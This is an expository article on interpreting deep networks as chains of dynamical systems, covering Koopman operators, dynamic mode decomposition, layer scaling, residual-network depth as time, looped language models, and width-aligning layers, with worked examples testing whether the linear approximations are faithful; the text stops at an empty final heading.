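# Deep networks as compositions of dynamical subsystems: delay embedding, linear approximation of layers, and the faithfulness of the resulting explanations

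## A network as a chain of maps

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Engineers can read every weight of a trained network, but they cannot tell from the weights alone what a given layer contributes to the output. One line of research addresses this problem with dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes under repeated application of a rule. Researchers divide the network into pieces, treat each piece as a small dynamical system, replace each system with a matrix, and use the algebra of the matrices to describe what the pieces do. Matrices are attractive substitutes because mathematicians understand them nearly completely through linear algebra. It is harder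 than one might expect to establish whether the resulting description is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network actually computes its output.

### Blocks, states and trajectories

In a feed-forward network, numbers flow from input to output without loops. Such a network is a composition of maps,

$$f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_2 \circ f_1,$$

where $f_1$ acts first. Each $f_i$ is a block: one layer, or several successive layers, treated as a single map from its input to its output. The analyst decides where to cut. Here is a toy network with three blocks:

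$$f_1(a,b) = \big(\max(0,\,a-b),\ \max(0,\,a+b-2)\big)$$
$$f_2(a,b) = \big(\max(0,\,2a-b),\ \max(0,\,b-1)\big)$$
$$f_3(a,b) = a-b$$

The input $(3,1)$ becomes $(2,2)$, then $(2,1)$, then the output $1$. Each of these vectors is a state, the activations at one point in the network. The input $(1,3)$ becomes $(0,2)$, then $(0,1)$, then $-1$. The midpoint of the two inputs is $(2,2)$. A network without nonlinear functions would return the average of the two outputs there, $0$, but this one returns $-1$ because $\max(0,\cdot)$, called ReLU, sets negative values to $0$.

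A trajectory is a sequence of states in which each state comes from applying a map to the previous one, and a snapshot is one recorded state of a trajectory. An input's successive states in the network form a trajectory, but with a different map at every step. In an autonomous system the same map acts at every step, and most of the theory that researchers want to borrow is about such systems. One way to get an autonomous system from a network is to apply a single block repeatedly to its own output. Starting from $(3,1)$, repeated use of $f_1$ gives $(2,2)$, $(0,2)$, and $(0,0)$, after which the state no longer changes. This trajectory differs from the network's after the first step, because the network applies $f_2$ to $(2,2)$ and gets $(2,1)$. The block $f_3$ cannot be iterated this way because it takes two numbers and returns one.

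Looking at networks this way is older than the attempt to explain them with it. E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, described deep networks as discrete dynamical systems whose basic step is a linear transformation followed by a nonlinear function on each component, and whose dimension can change from step to step. E wanted new learning methods rather than explanations, and pointed out that papers from the late 1980s had already mentioned a continuous version of the idea. The connection is tightest for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its own input:

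$$z_{l+1} = z_l + F(z_l, W_l).$$

Weinan E interpreted this as a step in numerically solving the differential equation $dz/dt = F(z, W(t))$, where the time $t$ corresponds to depth. The weights $W$ vary with $t$, so the system is still not autonomous.

### The Koopman operator and a map that becomes linear

An observable is a function of the state that one records in place of the state, or along with it. For the toy network, $a+b$ is an observable, and so is $a^2$. The Koopman operator $K$ of a map $f$ sends each observable $\psi$ to its value one step later:

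$$(K\psi)(x) = \psi(f(x)).$$

With $f = f_1$ and $\psi(a,b) = a+b$, the value of $K\psi$ at $(3,1)$ is $\psi(2,2) = 4$. The operator is linear for any $f$, because evaluating $\alpha\psi + \beta\varphi$ at $f(x)$ gives $\alpha\psi(f(x)) + \beta\varphi(f(x))$. However, $K$ acts on functions, and the space of functions on the states usually has infinitely many dimensions. Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931 for Hamiltonian systems, which describe mechanics without friction. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) links the recent wave of interest to data and workable algorithms, and describes finding a finite set of coordinates in which the dynamics look linear as a central open problem.

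A finite set of observables does the job exactly if $K$ sends each of them to a linear combination of the same set. $K$ then shrinks to an ordinary matrix. Replacing the state by a longer vector of observables, in the hope that the dynamics become closer to linear, is what lifting means. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, work through a case with two variables:

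$$x_1 \mapsto \lambda x_1, \qquad x_2 \mapsto \mu x_2 + (\lambda^2 - \mu)\,x_1^2.$$

The squared term rules out a two-by-two matrix acting on $(x_1, x_2)$. But the square has a very simple future of its own, since $(\lambda x_1)^2 = \lambda^2 x_1^2$. So one can carry $x_1^2$ along as a third coordinate:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix} \mapsto \begin{pmatrix} \lambda & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \mu & \lambda^2-\mu \\ 0 & 0 & \lambda^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

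Take $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.05$. The nonlinear map sends $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 0.85)$ and then to $(0.5, 0.2425)$. The matrix sends $(2, 1, 4)$ to $(1, 0.85, 1)$ and then to $(0.5, 0.2425, 0.25)$. The first two entries match the nonlinear map's output exactly at every step, so dropping the third entry recovers the state.

The matrix also shows, more clearly than the original formula, that $K$ merely multiplies the observable $x_2 - x_1^2$ by $\mu$, which makes this observable an eigenfunction of $K$. In the numerical example its values are $-3$, $-0.15$, $-0.0075$, while $x_1$ only halves at each step. States therefore quickly approach the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$, the "slow manifold" of this system, and then move slowly along it towards the origin. People hope to gain this kind of insight from a network layer.

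In this example, only vectors whose third entry is the square of the first correspond to a state of the original system, a restriction that matters later for editing. The matrix can also multiply vectors that correspond to no state, such as $(2, 1, 7)$.

Whether a small set of observables closes up like this depends on the choice of observables. For the one-variable map $x \mapsto x^2$, starting from $x$ requires adding $x^2$, then $x^4$, then $x^8$, and so on without end. For positive $x$, the logarithm closes at once, since $\ln x^2 = 2 \ln x$, but recovering $x$ then takes an exponential, which is itself nonlinear. Brunton and colleagues (2015) warn that finite closed sets containing the state are quite rare. They also claim, incorrectly, that a system with several isolated fixed points (states that the dynamics leave unchanged) can never have one. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman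 Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, constructed smooth systems, in any dimension above one, that have any chosen finite number of isolated fixed points and still become linear in more coordinates with the state among them. This is possible because a linear system can have a whole line of fixed points, and the curved surface of lifted states can cross that line in several separate places. However, the counterexamples don't provide a method for finding the right observables for a ReLU layer with hundreds of inputs.

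### The proposal of 2022

*Credit Assignment for Trained Neural Networks Based on Koopman Operator Theory* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies these techniques to the blocks of a trained network in five steps.

1. Cut the network into blocks. A block can be as fine as one layer, and the analyst can cut finely around the layers of interest and lump the others together.
2. Equalise the widths. Where a block's input and output differ in length, attach an auxiliary linear layer that makes them match.
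3. Generate snapshots by feeding each block's output back into the same block, over and over.
4. Fit a linear operator to the snapshots of each block by dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), which looks for the one matrix that best maps each snapshot to the next. Then undo the effect of the auxiliary layer.
5. Multiply the fitted matrices together as a stand-in for the whole network, and read off from each matrix how much credit its block deserves.

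In step 4, Liang and colleagues use the identity as their observable, so each matrix acts on the activations themselves, once the widths agree. Lifting to nonlinear observables made the two-variable example exactly linear, but this step does no lifting, despite the method's name. The quality of the approximation therefore depends on how nearly linear the block already is over the snapshots.

The word "credit" refers to how much each component of a system contributes to the final result. The paper traces the problem of measuring this to Marvin Minsky in 1961. During training, backpropagation handles a version of the problem by computing how the error responds to each weight. Liang and colleagues study it in a network that has already been trained, with a view to patching, formal specification and verification. In patching, an engineer looks for the smallest change to the weights that gives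 the network a property it lacked. Specification means stating a requirement, such as robustness to small disturbances of the input, and verification means trying to prove that the network meets it. An engineer who knew which blocks matter most would know where to look first. The experiments assign credit to the layers of LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, and compute pixel weights for a small fully connected network on the same task. Neither experiment patches or verifies anything, and Liang and colleagues call for more tests in practical domains.

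The preprint appeared in December 2022. Liang and colleagues (2024) published the work under the same title as a letter in *Frontiers of Computer Science*.

Researchers had applied Koopman theory to neural networks before that, in other ways. *Optimizing Neural Networks via Koopman Operator Theory* (2020) treats the network's weights and biases as the state and training time as time. It uses the operator to predict how the weights will change over a stretch of training, with the aim of making training faster. It does not describe what a trained layer does to an activation. *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (2021) comes closer, using the eigenvectors of a Koopman matrix to interpret how trained recurrent networks reach their decisions. Recurrent networks process a sequence one element at a time, so they have built-in time steps, which feed-forward networks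 lack.

In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024) replace single nonlinear layers of small trained networks with linear operators. In the preprint's conclusion, they claim the first application of Koopman theory with delay coordinates (vectors made by stacking several successive snapshots) to individual layers, and they do not cite Liang and colleagues. They make no claim of priority in the abstract of the version published in a workshop's proceedings (Aswani and colleagues, 2026). Liang and colleagues had already fitted Koopman operators to single layers, so any claim to be first depends on the delay coordinates. That claim has some support, because the 2022 procedure generates a series of snapshots but fits a matrix that takes only one snapshot at a time as input.

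### Three ways of getting a network right

An explanation of a network can be right about the output, the intermediate states, or the effect of an intervention. Even in the toy network above, it can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

The formula $(a-b)/2$ returns $1$ at $(3,1)$ and $-1$ at $(1,3)$, exactly as the network does, but nothing in it corresponds to $f_1$, $f_2$ or $f_3$. Testing its output on those two inputs alone would not reveal this difference. Aswani and colleagues report that a digit classifier still reaches up to 95.8% accuracy after they replace layers with linear predictions, compared with 97.2% for the original. This is better evidence than a match on two inputs, but it is still evidence about outputs.

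Now look at the intermediate states. On the same two inputs, $f_2$ sends $(2,2)$ to $(2,1)$ and $(0,2)$ to $(0,1)$. Exactly one matrix does both:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A least-squares fit to these two pairs would return $M$ with zero error. With $M$ in place of $f_2$, every state and output is correct for both inputs.

If we now run the input $(3,1)$ as far as the state $(2,2)$ and set the second entry to zero, the real block sends $(2,0)$ to $(4,0)$, and the network outputs $4$. With the matrix $M$ in place of the block, $(2,0)$ stays the same and the output is $2$. $M$ leaves the first entry unchanged whatever the second is, whereas $f_2$ doubles the first entry and subtracts the second. No method could have learned this from the two recorded pairs, because the second entry was $2$ in both.

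The purposes that Liang and colleagues name have different requirements. Patching a network means intervening on it, so a credit score meant to guide patching must accurately reflect the effect of changing a block. Verification must cover every input in some region, including inputs that no one has recorded. High accuracy on a test set does not show that either requirement is met.

Aswani and colleagues ask whether the linear form would let one "edit" a model. Aswani and Jabari (2026) take up this question in *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*. They treat the representations at successive layers as states, learn a lifting in which those states evolve linearly, and edit the linear dynamics for class unlearning, which removes a model's ability to recognise one chosen category. Such an edit is informative about the original network only if making the corresponding change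 inside that network has the same effect.

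## Where the time steps come from

Fitting a matrix to a block requires pairs consisting of a state and its successor. Running the network on one input gives one pair per block, because each block acts once. More inputs give more pairs but don't lengthen the trajectory, and much of the theory borrowed from dynamics is about long trajectories. To get long trajectories, researchers have iterated a block on its own output, trained extra layers placed before it, treated the network's depth as time, or studied networks that repeat a computation by design. The choice determines which map the fitted matrix approximates, and at which states.

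### Feeding a block its own output

Liang and colleagues take a state $y(0)$ that enters a block in the trained network and compute

$$y(k+1) = \tilde f(y(k)), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 2d-1,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the block together with whatever extra layer makes its input and output equally wide. They record the $2d+1$ snapshots $y(0), \dots, y(2d)$, with $d$ the smallest layer width in the block. One layer of their fully connected digit classifier goes from 64 numbers to 24. For that layer $d = 24$, which means 49 snapshots joined by 48 steps.

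This makes the system autonomous, but, as with the toy network, its trajectory differs from the network's own after one step, because the network never applies $f$ to $f(x)$. So only the first of the 48 transitions starts from a state that the network feeds to this block. The other 47 start from states that would be valid inputs only by coincidence, because the fifth number entering a layer is usually unrelated to the fifth number leaving it, even when the input and output widths are the same.

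Liang and colleagues justify the iteration by pointing out that training has already determined the block's map, whatever the concrete inputs. That is true of the map. It isn't true of a matrix fitted to the map, because a nonlinear function has different best linear approximations in different regions. The toy network from the previous section is enough to show the effect. Iterating $f_1$ from $(3,1)$ gives the transitions $(3,1) \to (2,2) \to (0,2) \to (0,0)$, and the least-squares matrix for these three is approximately

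$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.59 & -0.24 \\ 0.71 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The fit sends $(3,1)$ to about $(1.53, 2.24)$, whereas the block sends it to $(2,2)$. This is the only fitted transition that the network performs, and the fit gets it wrong because it also includes two transitions that never occur in the network. Fitting $f_1$ on the two real inputs instead would leave no error, as it did for $f_2$.

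Iteration also changes how much each transition counts. Suppose the block simply doubles its input, so that $W = 2I$, and there are no constants. After 48 steps,

$$y(48) = 2^{48}\,y(0) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}\,y(0).$$

Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, so a one per cent error at step $k$ counts $4^k$ times as much as a one per cent error at the start. The last transition carries three quarters of the total weight, while the first transition, which is the real one, carries about $4 \times 10^{-29}$ of it. This does no harm if the block is exactly linear, because the same matrix fits every transition. But if the block is only roughly linear at ordinary sizes and behaves differently at very large ones, the fitted matrix describes the block at states of size $10^{14}$.

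When the block doubles its input, all 49 snapshots are multiples of $y(0)$, so the data give no information about any other direction. The smallest matrix that fits them doubles $y(0)$ but maps every perpendicular vector to zero, although the block doubles those vectors too. Starting from many different inputs fixes this problem, but not the distorted weights.

If the block instead halves its input, with $W = I/2$, the last snapshot is $2^{-48}y(0)$, about $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$ times the first. The first four transitions then carry 99.6% of the weight, and the other 44 add almost nothing. It is good that the real transition dominates, but this also means that iterating the block had little point.

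Constants make the shrinking case worse. Starting from 10, the one-number block $x \mapsto x/2 + 1$ gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2, a fixed point. The late snapshots no longer vanish but pile up near 2, so most of the data describe a resting state that the network may never reach. A transition from 2 to 2 has a multiplier of 1, and many transitions close to this one raise the best single multiplier over 48 steps to about 0.83. The slope of the block is 0.5, and on the real transition, from 10 to 6, it multiplies by 0.6.

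Recording a single step from each of many inputs would avoid these problems, but the fit would then be an ordinary linear regression of a block's outputs on its inputs and would retain little of the dynamical system.

### Training extra layers

Aswani and colleagues acknowledge that inference has no time steps, so they create them by adding layers. In their simplest description, a trained network has two layers, $F_0$ followed by $F_1$, and $F_1$ is the layer to replace. They freeze both and insert a chain of new layers $G_0, \dots, G_9$ between them, each a linear map followed by ReLU, with as many outputs as inputs. They then train the new layers so that $F_1$ gives the same output as it did without them. They measure the mismatch with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. They call this procedure layer scaling. Deleting the inserted layers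 restores the original network.

Each input now yields 12 snapshots: the outputs of $F_0$, the ten new layers, and $F_1$. For a layer with eight inputs, these form an $8 \times 12$ table. Aswani and colleagues place the tables from up to 1,000 inputs side by side and fit one operator to the combined table. With the added layers, the scaled digit classifiers stay within 0.6 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

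Ten of the 11 transitions in such a trajectory belong to layers that the original network doesn't have. The training objective hardly restricts these layers, because it depends only on the output of $F_1$, and many chains of layers lead to the same output. For example, the outputs of $F_0$ have already passed through a ReLU, so they contain no negative numbers, and a new layer with an identity weight matrix and zero biases returns them unchanged. Ten such layers give zero loss. The trajectory is then the same state repeated 11 times, followed by the output of $F_1$, so it contains no more information than the original input-output pair. Training from a random start need not reach this solution. But whatever path the states take between the two ends, it reflects how the new layers were initialised and trained, and may have nothing to do with the layer under study.

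The inserted layers are also different maps, since each has its own weights. Layer scaling therefore produces a trajectory of a non-autonomous system, while the operator fitted afterwards is the same at every step. For example, if one layer doubles its input and the next halves it, the states run $1, 2, 1$, and the best single multiplier is 0.8, which describes neither layer. Delay coordinates can reduce this mismatch, because a window of several successive states may indicate how far along the chain the trajectory is. In the example, the window $(1, 2)$ is followed by $1$. With a window of ten states, though, the operator that replaces $F_1$ needs the outputs of the inserted nonlinear layers as input, so those layers have to stay in place when the "linearised" network runs.

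Unlike in self-iteration, the states start and end where the network's own states do, and the loss discourages the explosive growth in the doubling example. The drawback is that most of the recorded dynamics come from outside the network.

### Depth as time

The layers of a residual network serve as time steps, so every transition is one the network actually performs. Layer $l$ adds a correction $g_l(x_l)$ to its input $x_l$, so successive states have the same width, and one can record them as an input passes through. The difficulty is again that each layer has its own weights, which makes the system non-autonomous.

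A standard way to remove the time dependence is to make the layer number part of the state, so that $(x, l)$ goes to $(x + g_l(x),\, l+1)$. The combined map is formally time-independent, but it is at least as complicated as all the layers together. No trajectory returns to a layer it has left, so data from one depth give no information about another unless the layers happen to be similar.

Whether they are similar is an empirical matter. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured it in three language models, fitting linear operators to lifted states. They compared the eigenvalues from adjacent layers with a noise floor, the difference between two fits to separate halves of the data for one layer. The median difference between adjacent layers was 3.22 times the floor in GPT-2 small, 11.97 times in Gemma-2-2B and 6.12 times in Qwen3-8B-Base. A single operator fitted to all depths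 at once also predicted new transitions less well than separate ones:

| Model | Relative error, one operator per layer | Relative error, one operator for all depths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 |

For GPT-2 small, the pooled error is about 65% larger than the per-layer error. Dhor and Chen report this difference as 39% because they divide by the pooled error. The eigenvalues of a pooled operator describe an average over depth, not any individual layer.

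#### Inputs from other tokens

These language models are transformers, which keep a separate state for each token (a word or piece of a word). In every layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each state, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The same vector at the same layer can therefore lead to different next states in different sentences, so there is no map from $x_l$ to $x_{l+1}$ unless it accounts for the other tokens.

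Dhor and Chen bring them in as a control input $u_l$, the vector that attention adds:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l + m_l(x_l + u_l),$$

where $m_l$ is the feed-forward part. Engineers use the same form for a machine that someone steers from outside. Attention isn't really outside, however, because it also uses the token's own state to compute what it adds. The strongest correlation that Dhor and Chen could find between a combination of the lifted state's coordinates and a combination of the input's was 0.82 in GPT-2 small and about 0.95 in the other two models. The dependence is confined to a few directions, since the state explained only 8% to 22% of the input's variance overall. But it matters. When they removed the part of the input that the state explains and fitted again, the eigenvalues moved by 5.2 to 9.1 times the noise floor. Anyone who reads meaning into those eigenvalues has to say which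 convention produced them, and Dhor and Chen leave open which is right.

The alternative is to treat the states of all tokens as one long state. Attention then becomes part of the map, but the length of the state grows with the text.

#### Do trained residual networks follow a differential equation?

If the layers changed slowly with depth, non-autonomy would be less of a problem, because neighbouring layers would be nearly the same map. The comparison with differential equations also requires slow change. A neural ODE is a model that solves an equation $dx/ds = \varphi(x, s)$ whose right-hand side is a neural network. A residual network with $L$ layers approaches such a model as $L$ grows if each correction shrinks like $1/L$ and the weights approach a smooth function of the relative depth $l/L$. Theorists had often assumed both conditions.

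Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) tested these assumptions on trained weights in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*. They trained residual networks of many depths, some with about 10,000 layers, and found at least three scaling regimes, none of which matched the assumptions. In fully connected networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the weights did vary smoothly from layer to layer after rescaling, though the factor multiplying each correction shrank like $L^{-0.7}$ and the weights themselves shrank too. In the ReLU versions, a noisy component persisted however deep the network was, and the factor changed sign repeatedly across the layers. The noise matters more than the exponents for fitting operators, because it keeps adjacent layers different in the ReLU networks, while pooling a few neighbouring layers may be reasonable in the tanh networks. A follow-up, *Asymptotic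 Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), also reports at least three regimes, none of which match the assumptions.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, show why smoothness is necessary. They bound the gap between the network's states and the solution of a matching differential equation. The bound contains a factor $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of layers, but also a term for how fast the layers change with depth, which can grow as fast as $N$. In one of their examples, which needs no training, the weight $\theta$ alternates between $1$ and $-1$, and each layer adds $\theta^2/N$ to its input. Every layer therefore adds $1/N$, so a network that starts from 0 ends at 1. If the weight in the equation moves continuously between the two values, it passes through 0, where its square is small, and the solution ends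 at $1/3$. The gap is $2/3$ however many layers the network has.

Other results are positive, but depend on how training starts. For linear corrections, Sander and colleagues prove that if the weights of neighbouring layers start within order $1/N$ of each other, and the initial loss is small enough, the weights stay that close throughout training and approach a smooth function of depth. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that, at initialisation, independent random weights with corrections that shrink like $1/\sqrt{L}$ lead to a stochastic differential equation, which includes random noise, while weights sampled from a smooth function with $1/L$ scaling lead to an ordinary differential equation. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) gives conditions under which trained networks coincide with neural ODEs in the limit of large depth.

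Networks in ordinary use don't necessarily satisfy these conditions. Sander and colleagues failed to train ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with a method that recovers earlier states by running the approximate dynamics backwards. The method did succeed in refining very deep networks that started with the same weights in every layer. Whether a network closely follows a differential equation therefore seems to depend on initialisation, scaling and activation function, and one can't assume that a given model does. Even if it did, the system would still be non-autonomous, because the right-hand side of the equation changes with depth.

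### Networks that iterate by design

A recurrent network updates a hidden state, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, with the same $F$ for every element $x_t$ of its input sequence. The network is designed and trained to feed each hidden state back into $F$, so its trajectories are long and occur in normal operation. Only the inputs $x_t$ make the system non-autonomous.

Ilan Naiman and Omri Azencot analysed two such networks in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*. They recorded hidden states, expressed them in terms of their directions of greatest variation, and fitted one matrix that maps each state to the next. They discarded the inputs. To justify this, they supposed that the input sequence itself follows some unknown dynamics, and treated the hidden states as observations of that system.

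One network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 87% accuracy on test reviews. Its hidden state had 256 numbers, and each review took up 1,000 steps, padded with zeros where necessary. The fitted matrix had four eigenvalues of size above 0.99: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the pair $0.9942 \pm 0.0035i$. A component with an eigenvalue close to 1 decays slowly. It halves in about 198 steps if the eigenvalue is 0.9965, and in about 6,900 if it is 0.9999. Projecting the states onto two of the four eigenvectors highlighted positive words such as "amazing", and the other two responded to negative words such as "mess". The eighth eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad". An earlier analysis of the same task by other researchers had identified only one dominant direction.

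The other network learned to reproduce normal heartbeats from electrocardiograms, so that a poor reproduction would reveal an abnormal heartbeat. Four pairs of eigenvectors corresponded to peaks, troughs and other salient parts of a normal beat. When the matrix replaced the network's own update, the classifications matched the original classifications for more than 99% of reviews and more than 97% of heartbeats. The relative error in the hidden states was 0.095 for the reviews and 0.0056 for the heartbeats.

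One would expect discarding the inputs to produce this gap between the two errors. A heartbeat is regular enough that its past largely determines its future, but the present word of a review doesn't determine the next. The agreement on reviews also needs caution, because Naiman and Azencot mostly test the matrix by predicting one step ahead from the network's true state, which already contains the effect of every earlier word. Predicting no change might also do well, since the important eigenvalues are so close to 1. Most IMDB reviews are also far shorter than 1,000 words, so many of the recorded steps probably had zeros as input, and some of the slow eigenvalues may reflect the network's state barely changing during those steps. None of this undermines the match between eigenvectors and kinds of words, which is the more interesting finding.

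#### Looped language models

Looped, or depth-recurrent, language models bring iteration to transformers. They apply the same stack of layers several times before producing an output, and can spend more rounds on harder problems. Huginn, from 2025, is the model that researchers have examined most in this respect. If $z^r$ is the state of all tokens after $r$ rounds and $x$ is the text, then

$$z^{r+1} = F(z^r; x).$$

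The text stays the same from round to round, so the system is autonomous for any given text. $F$ includes the attention between tokens. Among transformers, these models come closest to meeting the assumptions of the borrowed theory.

The simplest behavior for such a system is to settle to a fixed point. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proves that if each round multiplies the distance to a fixed point by at most $\lambda < 1$, then $T$ rounds multiply it by at most $\lambda^T$. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that states in Huginn tend to approach fixed points, but at different times for different tokens. It counts a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% per round and stays below that level. Later tokens sometimes converge before earlier ones, and a token's position is only weakly correlated with when it converges (rank correlation 0.14).

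Looped models can also move in other ways. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that many settle into a constant cycle, in which the layers of the stack trace the same path in every round. Recording the state once per round then shows a fixed point, while recording it after every layer shows a loop. The paper links this stability to normalisation and to supplying the input again in each round. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) collects reports of orbits, slow drifts and movement that continues even after successive states have become very similar. It also cites work in which looped transformers ended up in different kinds of motion despite having the same architecture, training objective and performance.

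Convergence causes the same problem for fitted operators as in the example $x \mapsto x/2 + 1$. Once a token's state has converged, further rounds add near-copies of it, and the fit moves towards the identity. Subtracting the fixed point first and using only the rounds before convergence would help, but the right cut-off differs from token to token.

Some researchers now loop models that were not trained to loop. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) distinguishes methods that convert an ordinary pretrained model by further training from "training-free looping", which reuses the model recurrently without further training. Liang and colleagues treat a block in a similar way, but their goal is explanation rather than performance. Looping a block is more promising in a residual transformer than in a small digit classifier, because the transformer's layers all read from and add to a state of the same width.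 If a block works well on its own output, the objection about unfamiliar states is weaker for that block, although the original network still applies it only once.

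## Layers of different widths

Outside residual networks, most layers change the width of the state. The fully connected digit classifier of Liang and colleagues has layers of width 81, 128, 64, 24 and 10, so all four of its blocks change the width. The block from 64 to 24, with map $f$, cannot be iterated, like $f_3$ in the toy network. A linear approximation of this block is a matrix $K$ with 24 rows and 64 columns. It has no eigenvalues, because an eigenvector must satisfy $Kv = \lambda v$, and $v$ has 64 entries while $Kv$ has 24. Without eigenvalues there are no rates of growth or decay, which are usually what people want from dynamic mode decomposition.

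### An extra layer and its inverse

Liang and colleagues sort blocks into three types: S2L blocks widen the state, L2S blocks narrow it, and E2E blocks keep its width. Let $m$ be the input width and $n$ the output width. To a block that changes the width they attach a linear layer, an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ that turns the $n$ outputs into $m$ numbers. The aligned block $\tilde f(x) = A f(x)$ accepts its own output, so they can iterate it and fit an $m \times m$ matrix $\tilde K$ to the snapshots. Multiplying by an $n \times m$ matrix $B$ then undoes $A$:

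$$K \approx BAK \approx B\tilde K.$$

Ideally $BA$ would be the identity $I_n$. Liang and colleagues measure the departure from it with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and show that its least possible value is

$$\min \|BA - I_n\|_F = \sqrt{\max(n-m,\,0)}.$$

Any $B$ of full rank reaches this minimum if $A = B^+$, the Moore–Penrose inverse, which generalises the ordinary inverse to non-square matrices.

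Liang and colleagues prove this with a singular value decomposition, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose $n > m$. Since $BA$ has rank at most $m$, it sends at least $n-m$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors to zero, and $BA - I_n$ sends each of them to its negative, which has length 1. The squared Frobenius norm of $BA - I_n$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the images of any orthonormal basis, so it is at least $n-m$. If $B$ has full rank and $A = B^+$, then $BA$ is the perpendicular projection onto the $m$-dimensional column space of $B$. It fixes every vector in that space and sends every vector perpendicular to it to zero, so the norm is exactly $\sqrt{n-m}$. If $n \le m$, the column space of a full-rank $B$ is all of $\mathbb{R}^n$, so the projection is the identity and the norm is zero.

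For the block from 64 to 24, the error is therefore 0. For the block from 81 to 128 it is $\sqrt{47} \approx 6.86$, which is large compared with $\|I_{128}\|_F \approx 11.31$. The product $BA$ keeps 81 of the 128 output directions and deletes 47, so Liang and colleagues prefer blocks that don't widen the state. Where a widening block is unavoidable, they advise keeping the difference in width small. Merging the first two layers of the classifier into one block from 81 to 64 would bring the error to 0, but the two layers could then no longer be explained separately. Liang and colleagues treat every layer as its own block in their experiment, including the lossy one from 81 to 128.

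The loss is avoidable, although Liang and colleagues don't point this out. Let the columns of $X$ be the states that the block receives, and the columns of $F$ the outputs it returns. The aligned block returns $AF$, so the least-squares fit is $\tilde K = AFX^+$, and undoing the alignment gives

$$B\tilde K = BA\,FX^+.$$

The matrix $FX^+$ is the ordinary least-squares fit of the block's outputs to its inputs. When $BA = I_n$, the two procedures give the same operator. When the block widens the state, fitting $FX^+$ directly keeps the 47 directions, because the block has already produced all 128 numbers before $A$ compresses them. The fit therefore doesn't need the extra layer. $A$ only determines the states at which the analyst samples the block, and the remaining problem is with that choice of states.

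### What an exact inverse does not cure

The last block of the toy network, $f_3(a,b) = a - b$, is exactly linear and narrows the state from two numbers to one. Its matrix is $K = (1, -1)$. Here are three choices of $B$, all of full rank and all with error 0:

| $B$ | $A = B^+$, as a column | Trajectory from $(3,1)$ | Eigenvalues of $\tilde K = AK$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(2,0), (2,0), (2,0), \dots$ | $1$ and $0$ |
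| $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0,2), (0,-2), (0,2), \dots$ | $-1$ and $0$ |
| $(1, 1)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(1,1), (0,0), (0,0), \dots$ | $0$ and $0$ |

In every row $B\tilde K = (1,-1)$, which is correct, but the same block seems to settle at a fixed point, oscillate or die out depending on $B$. Liang and colleagues compute credit from $B\tilde K$, not from $\tilde K$, so the example isn't evidence against their scores. It does show that the eigenvalues of an aligned block depend on both the block and the extra layer.

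If the block is nonlinear, the choice of $A$ also changes $B\tilde K$, because it changes which inputs the data cover. In the block from 64 to 24, every state after the first has the form $A f(\cdot)$ and so lies in the column space of $A$, a 24-dimensional space that Liang and colleagues draw at random. Only the starting points carry information about the 40 perpendicular input directions. Each starting point gives 48 transitions, 47 of which start inside the 24-dimensional space. Together the 48 cover at most 25 dimensions, so the analyst needs at least 40 starting points to cover all 64. Even with thousands of starting points, 47 of every 48 transitions describe how the block behaves on a random 24-dimensional subspace of its input space.

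The network almost certainly never reaches that slice. If the previous layer ends in a ReLU, all 64 numbers entering the block are zero or positive. If the entries of $B$ are independent draws from a normal distribution, $A f(y(0))$ points in a uniformly random direction, and the chance that none of its 64 entries is negative is $2^{-64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-20}$.

The theorem also doesn't fix the scale of $B$. Doubling $B$ halves $A$ and leaves $BA$ unchanged, but in a ReLU block without constants it also divides the snapshot at step $k$ by $2^k$. So the arbitrary scale of $B$ determines whether the trajectory explodes or vanishes, and therefore which transitions dominate the fit.

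#### Averaging over ten draws

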